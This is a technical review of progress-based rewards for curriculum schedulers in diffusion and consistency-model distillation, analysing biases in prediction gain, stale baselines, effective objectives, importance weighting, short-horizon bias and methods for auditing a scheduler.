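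Self-prediction gain removes the bias by measuring the change in loss on a fresh batch $x'$. The first-order estimate becomes $\alpha\,g(x')\cdot g(x)$. Because the two batches are independent, its average is $\alpha\|\bar g\|^2$, which is the true progress to first order. The measure is unbiased even without this approximation, because progress is defined as the average fall in loss on fresh data.

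However, each measurement is noisier. On task B the two gradients can be 3 and 3, 3 and −1, −1 and 3, or −1 and −1. The corresponding self-prediction gains are 0.09, −0.03, −0.03 and 0.01. Their average of 0.01 is correct, but their standard deviation is 0.049, nearly five times the average. The scheduler would need 600 measurements to reduce the standard error to 20% of the progress, and both the generator and its progress would change while it collected them.

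Target prediction gain uses a fresh batch from the target task. Its first-order average is the learning rate times the dot product of the average gradients of the training and target tasks, so it favours tasks whose updates also help the target. Graves and colleagues point out that it tends to have high variance, and that early in training there may be no update that improves performance on a difficult target, even among those that prepare the network to learn it. Mean prediction gain measures the change across all tasks, as Kim and colleagues' reward does across noise levels. It picks the test task at random, which adds further variance.

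Gradient noise raises prediction gain but lowers true progress when the step size is not negligible. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) derives this for linear regression, where the expected improvement on the target contains a negative term proportional to the squared learning rate and the noise in the chosen task. A scheduler that knew the true gain on the target would therefore avoid noisy tasks unless they had other advantages. The paper proves that greedily following this exact gain is close to optimal in its regression setting if training averages the weights over the run. It leaves open whether an estimated gain would do nearly as well.

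### Tests of the progress signals

Graves and colleagues first tested the signals on a problem where the best allocation is known. They fitted 11 character-level models of increasing sophistication, numbered 0 to 10, to the King James Bible and generated a million characters from each. Text from model 0 is the least predictable, and text from model 10 has the most structure. The most efficient way to learn model 10's text is to train on it from the start. A signal that rewards noise as if it were progress should favour text from the low-numbered models.

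With most of the complexity signals, the scheduler moved quickly through the sources and then concentrated on number 10. With the loss-based signals, including prediction gain, it also moved towards the higher-numbered sources, but more slowly and less decisively. The bias in prediction gain was therefore not strong enough to keep the scheduler on the noisiest text. Each batch contained 32 sequences from one source, which would have averaged out much of the gradient noise.

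In the next test, the network had to read a sequence of random bits and repeat it a given number of times. Sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and the target was 13 repeats of a length-13 sequence. Training on the target alone failed completely, so the test needed a curriculum. With the gradient version of variational complexity gain as its reward, the scheduler first favoured short sequences with many repeats, then long sequences with few, and the network reached the target about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. Prediction gain, self-prediction gain and target prediction gain were somewhat faster than uniform sampling. L2 gain was much worse, and the gradient versions of prediction gain and L2 gain were worse still.

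The third test used bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. Prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling in speed and in the number of tasks completed. Self-prediction gain also beat uniform sampling on both measures, but by less, and most of the other signals did no better than uniform. Self-prediction gain plausibly did worse than prediction gain, despite being unbiased, because its extra variance did more damage than prediction gain's bias.

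Graves and colleagues concluded that uniform sampling is "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that it acts as a curriculum itself, because the tasks the network is learning fastest produce the largest gradients and so dominate the updates even when every task gets the same number of batches.

A small comparison in speech recognition fits the derivation better. In *A bandit approach to curriculum generation for automatic speech recognition* (2021), a bandit rewarded with prediction gain chose the harder, noisier tasks first, while the same bandit rewarded with self-prediction gain went from easy to hard. The paper suggests that harder examples contain more information for the model to learn. Gradient noise would produce the same order, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

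### Rewards for high loss and large gradients

Some schedulers skip the measurement of progress and reward high loss directly, as Online Data Mixing does, including the part that training can't remove.

The difference can be calculated exactly for a model whose only weight is an estimate of an unknown average. The model's loss is half the squared error, and its learning rate is 0.1. One task provides noisy measurements with a variance of 1, but the model's estimate already equals their average. The other task provides exact measurements, and the model's estimate is off by 0.5.

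| Reward | Noisy task, already learned | Exact task, still to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Prediction gain, one example | 0.095 | 0.024 |
| Prediction gain, batch of 32 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| True progress, one example | −0.005 | 0.024 |

With one example per update, the high-loss and prediction-gain rewards both favour the useless, noisy task by a factor of four. With a batch of 32, prediction gain favours the useful task. The high-loss reward still favours the noisy one, because a larger batch makes the loss estimate more precise but doesn't lower the loss. True progress on the noisy task is slightly negative because each update adds random error to an estimate that was already correct.

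*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem with learners that each track one number. In the basic test, one number drifts slowly, one never changes, and two are noisy distractors with a fixed average. At each step the scheduler chooses which number to observe, and only that number's learner updates its estimate. The paper compares 14 rewards, using over 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings and 200 runs of each.

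One of the simplest rewards is how much the chosen learner's estimate changes. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a distractor with a variance of 1 would yield a reward of about 0.08 per visit indefinitely, because the learner's estimate never stops moving. Linke and colleagues therefore also tested learners that lower their own learning rate when their errors keep changing sign, a pattern typical of noise, so that the reward from a distractor shrinks towards zero. They found that rewards for the amount of learning worked well with these learners. The fix is harder to apply to an image generator, where all the stages share the same weights and each update uses one learning rate.

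Rewarding a scheduler for choosing problems that a language model solves half the time has a similar weakness, because the model may not be improving on them, like the model that guesses coin tosses. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation doesn't fix this. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives an average absolute advantage of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at success rate p, which is still highest at p = 0.5. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, objected more generally to rewarding intermediate difficulty because it doesn't guarantee progress, and rewarded changes in performance instead.

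Gradient size can also be a misleading reward. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) notes that prompts from different domains can differ systematically in answer length, token probabilities and gradient size. A scheduler that rewards large gradients could therefore favour a domain even if it taught the model nothing useful.

### When the largest progress is the best choice

Suppose a scheduler could measure progress perfectly. Always choosing the task with the most immediate progress would still be the best policy only under certain conditions. Pappalardo and colleagues give three that are sufficient together:

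- every task matters equally
- training on one task doesn't immediately change performance on the others
- training on one task doesn't change how much the learner can gain from later training.

Few-step image generation is unlikely to meet any of these conditions. The stages share weights, and an update near a stage's clean end can make later updates farther from that end more useful. Nobody has established that a given fall in loss improves the finished image equally at every stage.

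Pappalardo and colleagues also distinguish past progress from future progress. Even an exact measurement of past progress describes an earlier version of the learner, and a task the learner has never succeeded at has no past progress to measure. Their schedulers therefore reserved part of the training for exploration. An imperfect estimate of progress can still be useful. In their tests with 256 equally important goals, a scheduler that used the absolute value of past progress beat both uniform sampling and sampling that favoured intermediate difficulty.

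*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) showed how a progress reward adds up over a run. The reward is the change in a task's score since the scheduler last chose that task. If a task scores 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40 on four visits, the rewards are 0.15, −0.05 and 0.20. The intermediate scores cancel (the sum telescopes), so the total is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Maximising the total reward over a whole run therefore means maximising the sum of the scores at each task's last visit.

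The cancellation removes any long-run reward for noise, because a lucky score at one step makes the next change smaller. Researchers still use this kind of scheduler. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), for example, applies Matiisen's bandit to groups of reasoning problems, with a reward based on validation performance.

### CACFM's reward as a fall in the baseline

CACFM's reward telescopes in a similar way. Tian and colleagues multiply the gap between a stage's baseline B and its new loss L by 100, then move the baseline 5% of the way towards the loss. If B′ is the updated baseline, then

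$$B-B'=0.05\,(B-L),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=100\,(B-L)=2000\,(B-B').$$

Every reward is therefore 2,000 times the amount by which the baseline falls. If a baseline starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.20, the rewards for that stage add up to 200, whatever happened in between. Adding up all four stages gives

$$\sum_k r_k = 2000\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(B_m^{\text{start}}-B_m^{\text{end}}\big).$$

This total and everything that follows about CACFM are derived from the published formula. The loss values in the examples are invented, and none of the problems they illustrate has been observed in a CACFM run.

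CACFM's reward has two strengths. The student hasn't yet trained on the batch that provides L, so the reward doesn't contain the variance term in prediction gain. It is also better than a reward for high loss, because a stage with a high loss that never improves gets no reward in the long run, once its baseline settles near that loss.

Individual rewards can still be very noisy. If the loss varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.01, the reward varies with a standard deviation of about 1. A stage whose loss falls steadily by 0.2 over 20,000 visits yields an average reward of only 0.02 per visit. Q-learning smooths the rewards, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the remaining noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, even if every visit updated the same table entry, so progress this slow would be hard to detect.

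The total reward also depends on the final baselines, which can differ from the final losses. If a stage's loss rises after the scheduler's last visit, its baseline does not change, so the total reward is higher than if the scheduler had revisited the stage and recorded the rise.

### A horizon of about ten updates

Tian and colleagues' scheduler maximises a discounted total of rewards rather than this simple total. With its discount factor of 0.9, the weights on present and future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The first ten rewards carry 65% of that weight, so the order of the choices matters.

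The delay in CACFM's reward makes this more important, because an update can earn credit for improving its own stage only on later visits. Suppose one update permanently lowers a stage's loss by 0.001. As the baseline catches up, this improvement adds 2 to the undiscounted total. Its discounted value at the time of the update depends on how often the scheduler returns:

| Next visits to the stage | Discounted value of the improvement |
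|---|---|
| Every update | 0.62 |
| Every 4th update | 0.17 |
| Every 40th update | 0.0015 |

The same improvement counts about 400 times more if the scheduler stays at a stage than if it returns to it every 40 updates. A stage that already gets most of the training therefore has an advantage unrelated to how much the student learns there. The table's estimates of later rewards can eventually let the scheduler give credit for slower effects, but they use the same discount.

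The main argument for Q-learning is that one choice can prepare for another. A ten-update horizon can capture this when the benefit comes almost immediately, but it gives little weight to an early phase of training that makes a different stage easier to learn thousands of updates later.

### Stages with out-of-date baselines

A baseline changes only when the scheduler picks its stage. Suppose the scheduler has neglected stage 4, whose baseline is 0.20. Updates to other stages have meanwhile changed the shared weights and raised the loss on stage 4 to 0.26. On the next visit, the reward is

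$$100\,(0.20-0.26)=-6.$$

If the loss stays at 0.26, later visits also produce negative rewards until the baseline rises to match it. The negative rewards total 2000 × (0.20 − 0.26) = −120, with 90% of this in the first 45 visits. The scheduler is penalised for choosing to return to stage 4, although its choices to train other stages caused the damage.

The same can happen even if returning to stage 4 helps. Suppose each visit lowers the loss there by 0.002. The first reward is still −6, and the rewards stay negative for 18 visits, which discourages the scheduler from returning even though the student improves each time. Over those visits the loss falls from 0.26 to about 0.224, but the rewards add up to about −49. If the scheduler returns only through random exploration, the 18 visits take about 720 updates.

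The opposite error occurs when training on other stages improves a neglected one. If the neglected stage's loss has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15, the next visit earns a reward of 100 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 5, although the student did not train on that stage while its loss fell. If the loss then stays at 0.15, the rewards from repeated visits eventually add up to 100. These rewards encourage the scheduler to spend updates on a stage that was already improving without direct training.

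This second error is probably less harmful, because the extra reward fades as the baseline falls and the stage the scheduler selects might still benefit from direct training. In the first case, the reward discourages training on the stage that has just become worse.

### Larger losses earn larger rewards

Giving each stage its own baseline removes the difference in level between their losses but not the difference in scale. If one stage's baseline falls by 10%, from 0.30 to 0.27, its rewards add up to 60. If another stage's baseline falls by 10%, from 0.10 to 0.09, its rewards add up to 20. The total reward is three times as large for the first stage, even though the proportional improvement is the same.

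The reward also scales with any weights in the consistency loss. If a designer doubled the loss weight on one stage, that stage's losses and rewards would double, even if the student's predictions were the same. Graves and colleagues' rescaling wouldn't solve this, because it uses a single set of percentiles for all tasks.

Dividing each reward by the stage's baseline would give both stages in the example the same total for small falls in loss. That would be fairer only if equal percentage reductions mattered equally. A stage close to its lowest possible loss might achieve only a 2% reduction, yet that could remove a visible flaw from the image. Neither the absolute nor the proportional scale measures image quality, so choosing between them requires evidence about finished images.

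Batch-to-batch noise may also be larger at stages with larger losses. This noise averages out of the rewards, but Q-learning takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. If two estimates have a true value of 0 and each is independently off by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, their maximum is 0.2 three-quarters of the time and −0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. Noise can therefore make a state look more valuable than it is, even when the rewards are unbiased.

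### What could offset these effects

Exploration prevents the scheduler from abandoning a stage, since each one gets at least 2.5% of the updates on average. A stage that gets a quarter of the updates has a fairly recent baseline, because the scheduler returns to it about every four updates. The stale-baseline problem arises only when the scheduler neglects a stage whose loss changes quickly during training on the others.

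Random visits help the student because they train the stage regardless of its reward, but they don't necessarily correct the scheduler's preferences. If the loss rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.26 over 14 exploratory visits, the baseline lags behind it, and the reward at the end is still about −4. In that case, exploration spreads the penalty over more visits.

The penalty could be rare because the stages share weights. If training one stage usually helps the others, their losses fall together and few baselines are too low, so unearned positive rewards would be the more common problem. Earlier experiments on diffusion models found substantial interference between noise levels, but CACFM's four stages may interfere less.

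Another option is to reward any change in performance, good or bad. Matiisen and colleagues use the absolute value of estimated progress so that the scheduler returns to tasks the student is forgetting. This improved almost all their algorithms. Portelas and colleagues also use absolute progress, partly to detect lost skills. In CACFM, this rule would change the reward of −6 to +6 and send the scheduler back to the damaged stage.

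Taking absolute values stops positive and negative noise from cancelling. With the batch noise assumed earlier, a stage that had stopped improving would still yield a reward of about 0.8 per visit indefinitely. Matiisen and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the rewards before taking the absolute value. Portelas and colleagues take the absolute difference between individual results, so random variation adds to their measure of progress. Even so, their scheduler did better than random sampling in a test where most of the available tracks were impossible for a short-legged walking robot. It mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, compared with more than 20% for a hand-made curriculum.

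CACFM's ranking of losses could also help. When a neglected stage moves to the top of the ranking, the scheduler uses a different row of its table, where that stage may have a high entry from earlier in the run. This works only if the program measures the stage's current loss, since a stored loss would not show the rise. The ranking also leaves out the baselines. A stage with a loss of 0.26 earns −6 if its baseline is 0.20 and +2 if its baseline is 0.28, but the ranking can be the same in both cases, so the table stores one estimate where it needs two.

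## How the schedule changes what the generator learns

When the stages share weights, the proportion of updates that each stage gets helps determine the generator's final weights. A misleading reward is therefore a more serious problem than it would be if it only sent updates to the wrong stage for a while and the generator still reached the same weights.

### The effective objective

Suppose the scheduler picks stage m with probability p(m), and the program then takes a gradient step on that stage's loss $L_m$. Averaged over the scheduler's choice, the gradient is

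$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(m)\,\nabla L_m(\theta)=\nabla\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(m)\,L_m(\theta)\Big].$$

The probabilities can move inside the gradient because the scheduler sets them before the step, using only its table and earlier losses. The bracketed sum is the effective objective. Uniform sampling makes it the plain average of the stage losses, and any other choice gives some stages more weight.

A student with a single weight θ trains on two stages, with losses $L_1=\theta^2$ and $L_2=(\theta-1)^2$. The stage 1 loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the stage 2 loss at θ = 1. If stage 2 gets a fraction p of the updates, the effective objective is $(1-p)\theta^2+p(\theta-1)^2$. Its slope is 2θ − 2p, so training settles around θ = p.

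| Updates on stage 2 | θ | Loss on stage 1 | Loss on stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

The second student has a higher total loss, and longer training on the same schedule wouldn't lower it, because θ = 0.8 already minimises the effective objective.

Whether the second student is worse depends on how much each stage matters to the finished image. If stage 2 matters four times as much as stage 1, a fair score weights their losses by 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted loss is then 0.16 for the skewed schedule and 0.25 for the equal one. Every schedule therefore implicitly weights the stages, and a scheduler rewarded only for progress sets those weights without any information about finished images.

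If each stage has its own weight, stage 1's weight goes to 0, stage 2's goes to 1, and the total loss goes to zero under any schedule that keeps training on both. The schedule changes only how fast this happens. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update on a stage moves its weight 2% of the way to its target, so removing 99% of the error takes about 228 updates on that stage. Equal sampling gets both stages there after about 456 total updates. With 80% of the updates on stage 2, that stage gets there after about 285 total updates, but stage 1 needs 1,140.

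Real networks fall between these two cases. If the two stages need values of the shared weight that differ by d, a schedule with share p adds

$$2d^2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

to the total loss, compared with equal sampling. A large student can keep d small, because it has room to respond differently to different noise levels. A small student has to compromise more, so a skewed schedule is likely to cost it more at the neglected stages. The same may apply to a student that trains only a small set of added weights. *RayFlow*, for example, trains 197 million weights to distil SDXL, which it lists at 3.5 billion. This is an inference from the toy example, and testing it would require running the same schedules on students of several sizes.

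The order of the updates matters too. With one shared weight and the same learning rate, alternating between the stages at every update keeps θ within about 0.005 of 0.5. Alternating in blocks of 100 updates gives each stage the same overall share, so a chart of average shares over a whole run would look identical. But θ now swings between about 0.12 and 0.88, and the total loss at the end of a block is about 0.79. The final phase of a curriculum therefore has a particularly strong influence on the student, unless the learning rate is very small by then.

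### Keeping the original objective

A program can undo the change of objective by multiplying the chosen stage's loss by 1/(M p(m)), a correction called importance weighting. The average gradient becomes

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\frac{1}{M\,p(m)}\,\nabla L_m=\frac1M\sum_m\nabla L_m,$$

which is the gradient under uniform sampling. In the example with 80% of updates on stage 2, the weights are 0.625 for stage 2 and 2.5 for stage 1, and θ settles around 0.5 again. The correction works only if every stage has a positive probability, because no weight can make up for a stage that the scheduler never picks.

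The correction usually increases variance. At θ = 0.5, the two stages have gradients of 1 and −1. Equal sampling gives a variance of 1, but the corrected 80/20 schedule gives 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.56. In *Same Flow, Different Paths*, Tyurin (2026) proved for a one-weight flow-matching model that the number of updates needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to this kind of variance. His comparisons changed the path between image and noise but kept the objective exactly the same. He also showed that lowering the variance can slow training if the objective is allowed to change.

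For CACFM, the correction would be easy to calculate but hard to use. Once exploration has fallen to 10%, the scheduler picks its preferred stage with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025, so their weights would be 0.27 and 10 respectively. If all four stages had gradients of equal length, the mean squared gradient would be about 7.6 times that of uniform sampling. A larger batch wouldn't reduce the variance from the choice of stage, because CACFM picks one stage for the whole batch. Many training programs also clip unusually large gradients, and a clipped correction no longer restores the original objective. Ma and colleagues give a similar warning about clipping weighted loss estimates.

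Some schedules reduce the variance of the gradient. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for a corrected sampler, which is to sample each noise level in proportion to its typical gradient length. The same rule applies to stages. If stage 1 has gradients of length 3 and stage 2 has gradients of length 1, the best split is 75% of samples from stage 1 and 25% from stage 2. The mean squared gradient is then 4, compared with 5 under uniform sampling and 9.3 if the shares are reversed.

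A corrected scheduler therefore has a different purpose from a curriculum. It can make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy, but it gives no extra weight to the stages it visits more often, because each visit counts for less. Designers who want a stage to have more influence have to drop or weaken the correction. If they raise the correction to a power λ between 0 and 1, the effective weight on stage m is proportional to $p(m)^{1-\lambda}$. With λ = 0.5, the 80/20 schedule settles at θ = 0.67, with a total loss of 0.56.

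### Methods that keep or drop the correction

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, kept it. They wanted to train directly on the variational bound, whose terms differ enormously in size between noise levels, and found that uniform sampling made the gradients very noisy. Their sampler used

$$L_{\text{vlb}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_t}\Big[\frac{L_t}{p_t}\Big],\qquad p_t\propto\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L_t^2]}.$$

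If two noise levels have typical losses of 4 and 1, the sampler picks the first 80% of the time and divides its loss by 0.8. It picks the second 20% of the time and divides its loss by 0.2, so both weighted losses are 5. The program stored the last ten losses for each of 4,000 noise levels and sampled uniformly until every level had ten.

The sampler made training on the bound much less noisy and gave Nichol and Dhariwal their best likelihoods. It didn't help with another, less noisy objective they tried. The formula uses the size of the loss in place of the size of the gradient, which takes more compute to measure. It therefore minimises the variance of the measured loss, but only approximately minimises the variance of the updates.

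More recent methods correct for how often they sample each noise level. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) divides by the sampling density for both a hand-designed and a learned sampler. Bettencourt and colleagues also make this correction, in systems where a frozen diffusion model supplies gradients to something else, such as a 3D scene or a student model. In text-to-3D generation, choosing noise levels this way reduced the variance by about as much as 20% more compute would. In one-step distillation, their combined techniques cut gradient variance by a factor of ten but didn't improve FID. Gradient noise from sampling apparently wasn't limiting that student, so a scheduler that only reduced this noise would have helped little.

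*RayFlow* starts from the same theory, and its derivation includes the correction. But its printed training algorithm samples noise levels from the learned distribution and then minimises the ordinary squared error without dividing by anything. The distribution is supposed to be proportional to the loss. If it tracked the current losses exactly, the average gradient would be proportional to

$$\sum_t L_t\,\nabla L_t=\nabla\Big[\tfrac12\sum_t L_t^2\Big],$$

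so training would minimise the sum of the squared losses, which puts extra weight on the levels with the largest errors. The learned sampler lowered FID from 4.8 to 4.0 on COCO images. That could be a real benefit of the new objective, but the comparison doesn't show that lower variance caused it.

Kim and colleagues also train without a correction, and suggest that the sampler can absorb the variational bound's weights if necessary. Their reward gives some protection, because it falls if the sampler's choices make the bound worse. CACFM's published algorithm has neither a correction nor a reward that covers all the stages.

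### Rewards that look only a short way ahead

Even a reward based on the right objective can mislead a scheduler if it covers too few updates. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in programs that automatically tune a learning rate. These programs adjust the learning rate to minimise the loss after a certain number of updates, called the horizon. Tuning can take thousands of trials, each running to the horizon, so researchers often use horizons of around 100 updates for training runs that are far longer.

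To analyse the problem exactly, Wu and colleagues used a noisy quadratic loss:

$$\hat L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(\theta_i-c_i)^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction i, and $c_i$ is a random target that changes at every update but averages to the true optimum. A high learning rate makes the weights jump around in high-curvature directions, while a low one makes progress very slow in low-curvature directions.

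A case with two directions shows the conflict. The first has a curvature of 1 and targets with a variance of 1, and its weight is already fluctuating around the optimum at a learning rate of 0.5. The second has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise, and its weight starts 10 away from its optimum. The loss in the table excludes the part that no choice of weights can remove.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss at the next update | Loss after 500 updates |
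|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.0050 | 0.170 |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.0155 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 for 450 updates, then 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.019 |

A program that looked only one update ahead would choose the low rate, because it immediately reduces the fluctuations. It would make the same choice at the next update, and the second weight would hardly move. Under the best of the three schedules, the fluctuations continue until nearly the end and then disappear over 50 updates.

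Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 dimensions. After 250 updates, the greedy schedule, which always chose the best learning rate and momentum for the next update alone, had an expected loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimised for final loss reached 4.25. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. They also proved that, at least for gradient descent without momentum, greedy learning rates are optimal when curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The bias therefore requires both noise and uneven curvature, and neural-network training usually has both.

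Their tests on small neural networks were consistent with this. On the MNIST digits, they compared learning-rate schedules tuned for 100 updates with schedules tuned for 20,000. After 20,000 updates, the schedule tuned for 100 had a training loss more than a thousand times higher, although the difference in classification errors was less drastic. In another test, a program adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five updates ahead. Whatever the starting rate, the program soon reduced it so much that learning became very slow.

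Using one batch for the whole five-update lookahead removed the randomness but caused the opposite error, setting learning rates so high that training became unstable. Prediction gain has a related weakness because it also tests an update on the batch that produced it.

### What carries over to curricula

A curriculum scheduler with a short horizon also can't give proper credit to a choice whose benefit comes later. The noisy quadratic doesn't show how often such choices arise in curricula.

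The problem appears when a stage's loss starts to fall only after many updates. Suppose stage A's loss falls by 0.0001 at every update, while stage B's loss stays flat for its first 100 updates and then falls by 0.001 at each one. Over 1,000 updates, training only on A would reduce its loss by 0.1, and training only on B would reduce its loss by 0.9. But with CACFM's discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten updates, the estimated value of training on A at the start is nearly 4,000 times that of training on B. Random exploration would eventually give B its first 100 updates, but if B received only 2.5% of all updates, this would take about 4,000 iterations.

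This kind of delay is plausible in consistency distillation, where correct outputs have to spread from the clean end of a stage towards its noisy end, but whether it lasts long enough to mislead CACFM's scheduler is conjecture. The error that Wu and colleagues found, a learning rate that falls too soon, may have no counterpart when a scheduler chooses stages. There could be one if some stages produce small, steady gradients that reduce fluctuations in the shared weights, since extra updates on those stages would act somewhat like a lower learning rate. However, none of Wu and colleagues' experiments involved a curriculum.

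The evidence from diffusion training is mixed. The lead changed during Sun's CIFAR-10 runs, which shows that early results can mislead. But Kim and colleagues reward their sampler for the effect of a single update, and it still finished with a lower FID than uniform sampling. A scheduler with a short horizon can evidently be useful, even if a longer one would have been better.

### Rewarded for one loss, responsible for three

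CACFM's scheduler also affects losses that its reward leaves out. Let $C_m$, $D_m$ and $A_m$ be the consistency, DMD and adversarial losses when the student's input comes from stage m. The effective objective is

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\big(C_m+0.5\,D_m+0.1\,A_m\big),$$

but the reward depends only on $C_m$. Suppose an update on stage 1 lowers the consistency loss by 0.02 and leaves the other two unchanged. An update on stage 4 lowers the consistency loss by 0.01 and the DMD loss by 0.05. The total falls by 0.02 in the first case and by 0.035 in the second, but the reward favours stage 1.

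The choice of stage probably also affects the discriminator, because it gets few examples from a neglected stage and may give poor feedback on them.

Tian and colleagues argue that exploration, together with the DMD and adversarial losses, avoids reward hacking, in which a learner raises its reward without achieving what its designers intended. Those losses constrain the student's images, but they don't stop the scheduler from favouring a stage whose consistency loss is falling for reasons unrelated to image quality.

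One option is to apply importance weights only to the DMD and adversarial losses. The scheduler could then shift the emphasis of the consistency loss, which it measures, without shifting that of the other two. But the weights of 10 at rarely chosen stages would make those already noisy losses noisier, so the scheduler would probably have to choose stages more evenly.

A reward based on all three losses still wouldn't measure FID or human preference, which Tian and colleagues use to judge the finished model. Nichol and Dhariwal's results show how far a training objective and image quality can diverge. They compared the variational bound, trained with their corrected sampler, with a hybrid objective that mostly uses the unweighted error in the predicted noise. For noise prediction, the two objectives differ mainly in how much weight they give each noise level. In the table, negative log-likelihood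 is the number of bits the model needs per colour value to encode an image. Lower is better in both columns.

| Dataset and updates | Objective | Negative log-likelihood | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 64×64, 1.5M | Hybrid | 3.57 | 19.2 |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1.5M | Variational bound | 3.53 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 500K | Hybrid | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 500K | Variational bound | 2.94 | 11.47 |

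Training on the bound improved the likelihood on both datasets but more than doubled the FID, and Nichol and Dhariwal generally preferred the hybrid objective. A scheduler rewarded for likelihood would have favoured the model with the worse images. The example also counts against assuming that importance weighting is safer, because the weighting preserved an objective that produced a poor FID.

The consistency loss is more closely related to the images, but Wang and colleagues proved their guarantee only for a student whose loss has reached zero. Using FID itself as the reward would take far too much computation. One measurement on 15,000 images, at four steps each, requires 60,000 passes through the student, so designers could measure FID at a few checkpoints but not after every update.

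## Methods for auditing a scheduler

An audit has to establish whether the scheduler's reward rises when the generator learns, and whether following that reward produces a better generator than a simpler schedule would. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute, because a serious failure in one of them can make the others unnecessary. The compute estimates in this section assume a four-stage distilled student trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 32 images. The losses, rewards and scores in the worked examples are invented unless a named study reports them.

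### A written goal and a complete log

Before the run, the designers should write down a goal that a measurement could contradict, such as a four-step FID at least 0.5 lower than uniform sampling achieves with the same compute, with no group of prompts more than two points worse. "Better images" is too vague. If the designers choose the metric after seeing the results, they can pick whichever one favours their scheduler.

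For every update, the program then records:

- the state that the scheduler used and the probability it gave each stage
- the stage it picked, and whether the pick was random exploration
- the loss, the baseline before and after the update, and the reward
- the table entry or network output that changed.

At 20 numbers per update and four bytes per number, the log for the whole run takes up about 8 megabytes.

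The auditor first recomputes every reward from the logged losses and baselines. If the reward is proportional to the fall in a running baseline, each stage's total reward must also match the difference between its first and last baselines. A mismatch means the program has a bug, which the designers should fix before anyone runs another test.

The log needs a separate flag for exploration because a random pick can select the stage the scheduler would have chosen anyway. With 10% exploration, 100,000 updates include about 10,000 random picks, or 2,500 for each of four stages. These picks are especially useful to an auditor because the scheduler otherwise chooses a stage mostly when its reward estimate for that stage is high, which distorts comparisons between stages.

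The log also gives each stage's share of the updates. If the shares are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the overall allocation is nearly uniform, so any improvement over uniform sampling must come from the order of the choices or from another part of the method.

### Comparing the reward with measured progress

The next test needs 20 checkpoints (saved copies of the generator from different points in the run) and 1,000 held-out images for each stage. At each checkpoint, the auditor makes four copies of the generator and trains each on a different stage for 100 updates. The program measures each copy's held-out error at all four stages before and after these updates, and records the average reward the scheduler would have received. All four copies start with the same weights, so differences between them come mainly from the choice of stage.

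Both measurements should use the same images and the same noise. If the error varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, averages over two different sets of 1,000 images typically differ by about 0.0045 by chance, which would hide an improvement of 0.002. If the change in error varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.01, reusing the images reduces the uncertainty to about 0.0003.

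In consistency distillation, the consistency loss can fall when the student and its slow copy produce the same wrong output. A better held-out measure is the distance between the endpoint of the student's jump and the point the teacher reaches in many small steps. Computing these reference points for the 4,000 images, with 25 teacher steps each, takes 100,000 passes through the teacher, but the auditor can reuse the points throughout the audit.

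The auditor should calculate the correlation between reward and progress both overall and for each stage. If stage 1 usually has both larger rewards and faster progress than stage 4, the overall correlation can be high even if the reward doesn't fall when progress at stage 1 stops. A reward might also follow progress closely within every stage but be ten times larger at one of them, so that the scheduler compares the stages wrongly.

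The most direct measure is how often the stage with the highest reward is also the one where training most reduced total held-out error. With four stages, random guessing would be right at about five of the 20 checkpoints on average, and at nine or more only 4% of the time. The 4% is a rough guide because checkpoints from one run are not independent. A score close to guessing counts against the reward, as does a stage where rewards stay positive while held-out error rises.

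The extra training takes 20 × 4 × 100 = 8,000 updates, or 8% of the run. The measurements process 400,000 images, an eighth of the number in the main run, and need no gradients.

### Regret and its substitutes

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar check on schedulers that choose practice levels, such as mazes, for reinforcement-learning agents. Many of these schedulers are meant to favour levels with high regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's return. If the best policy earns 0.9 and the agent earns 0.3, the regret is 0.6. An impossible level has zero regret because the best policy fails there too.

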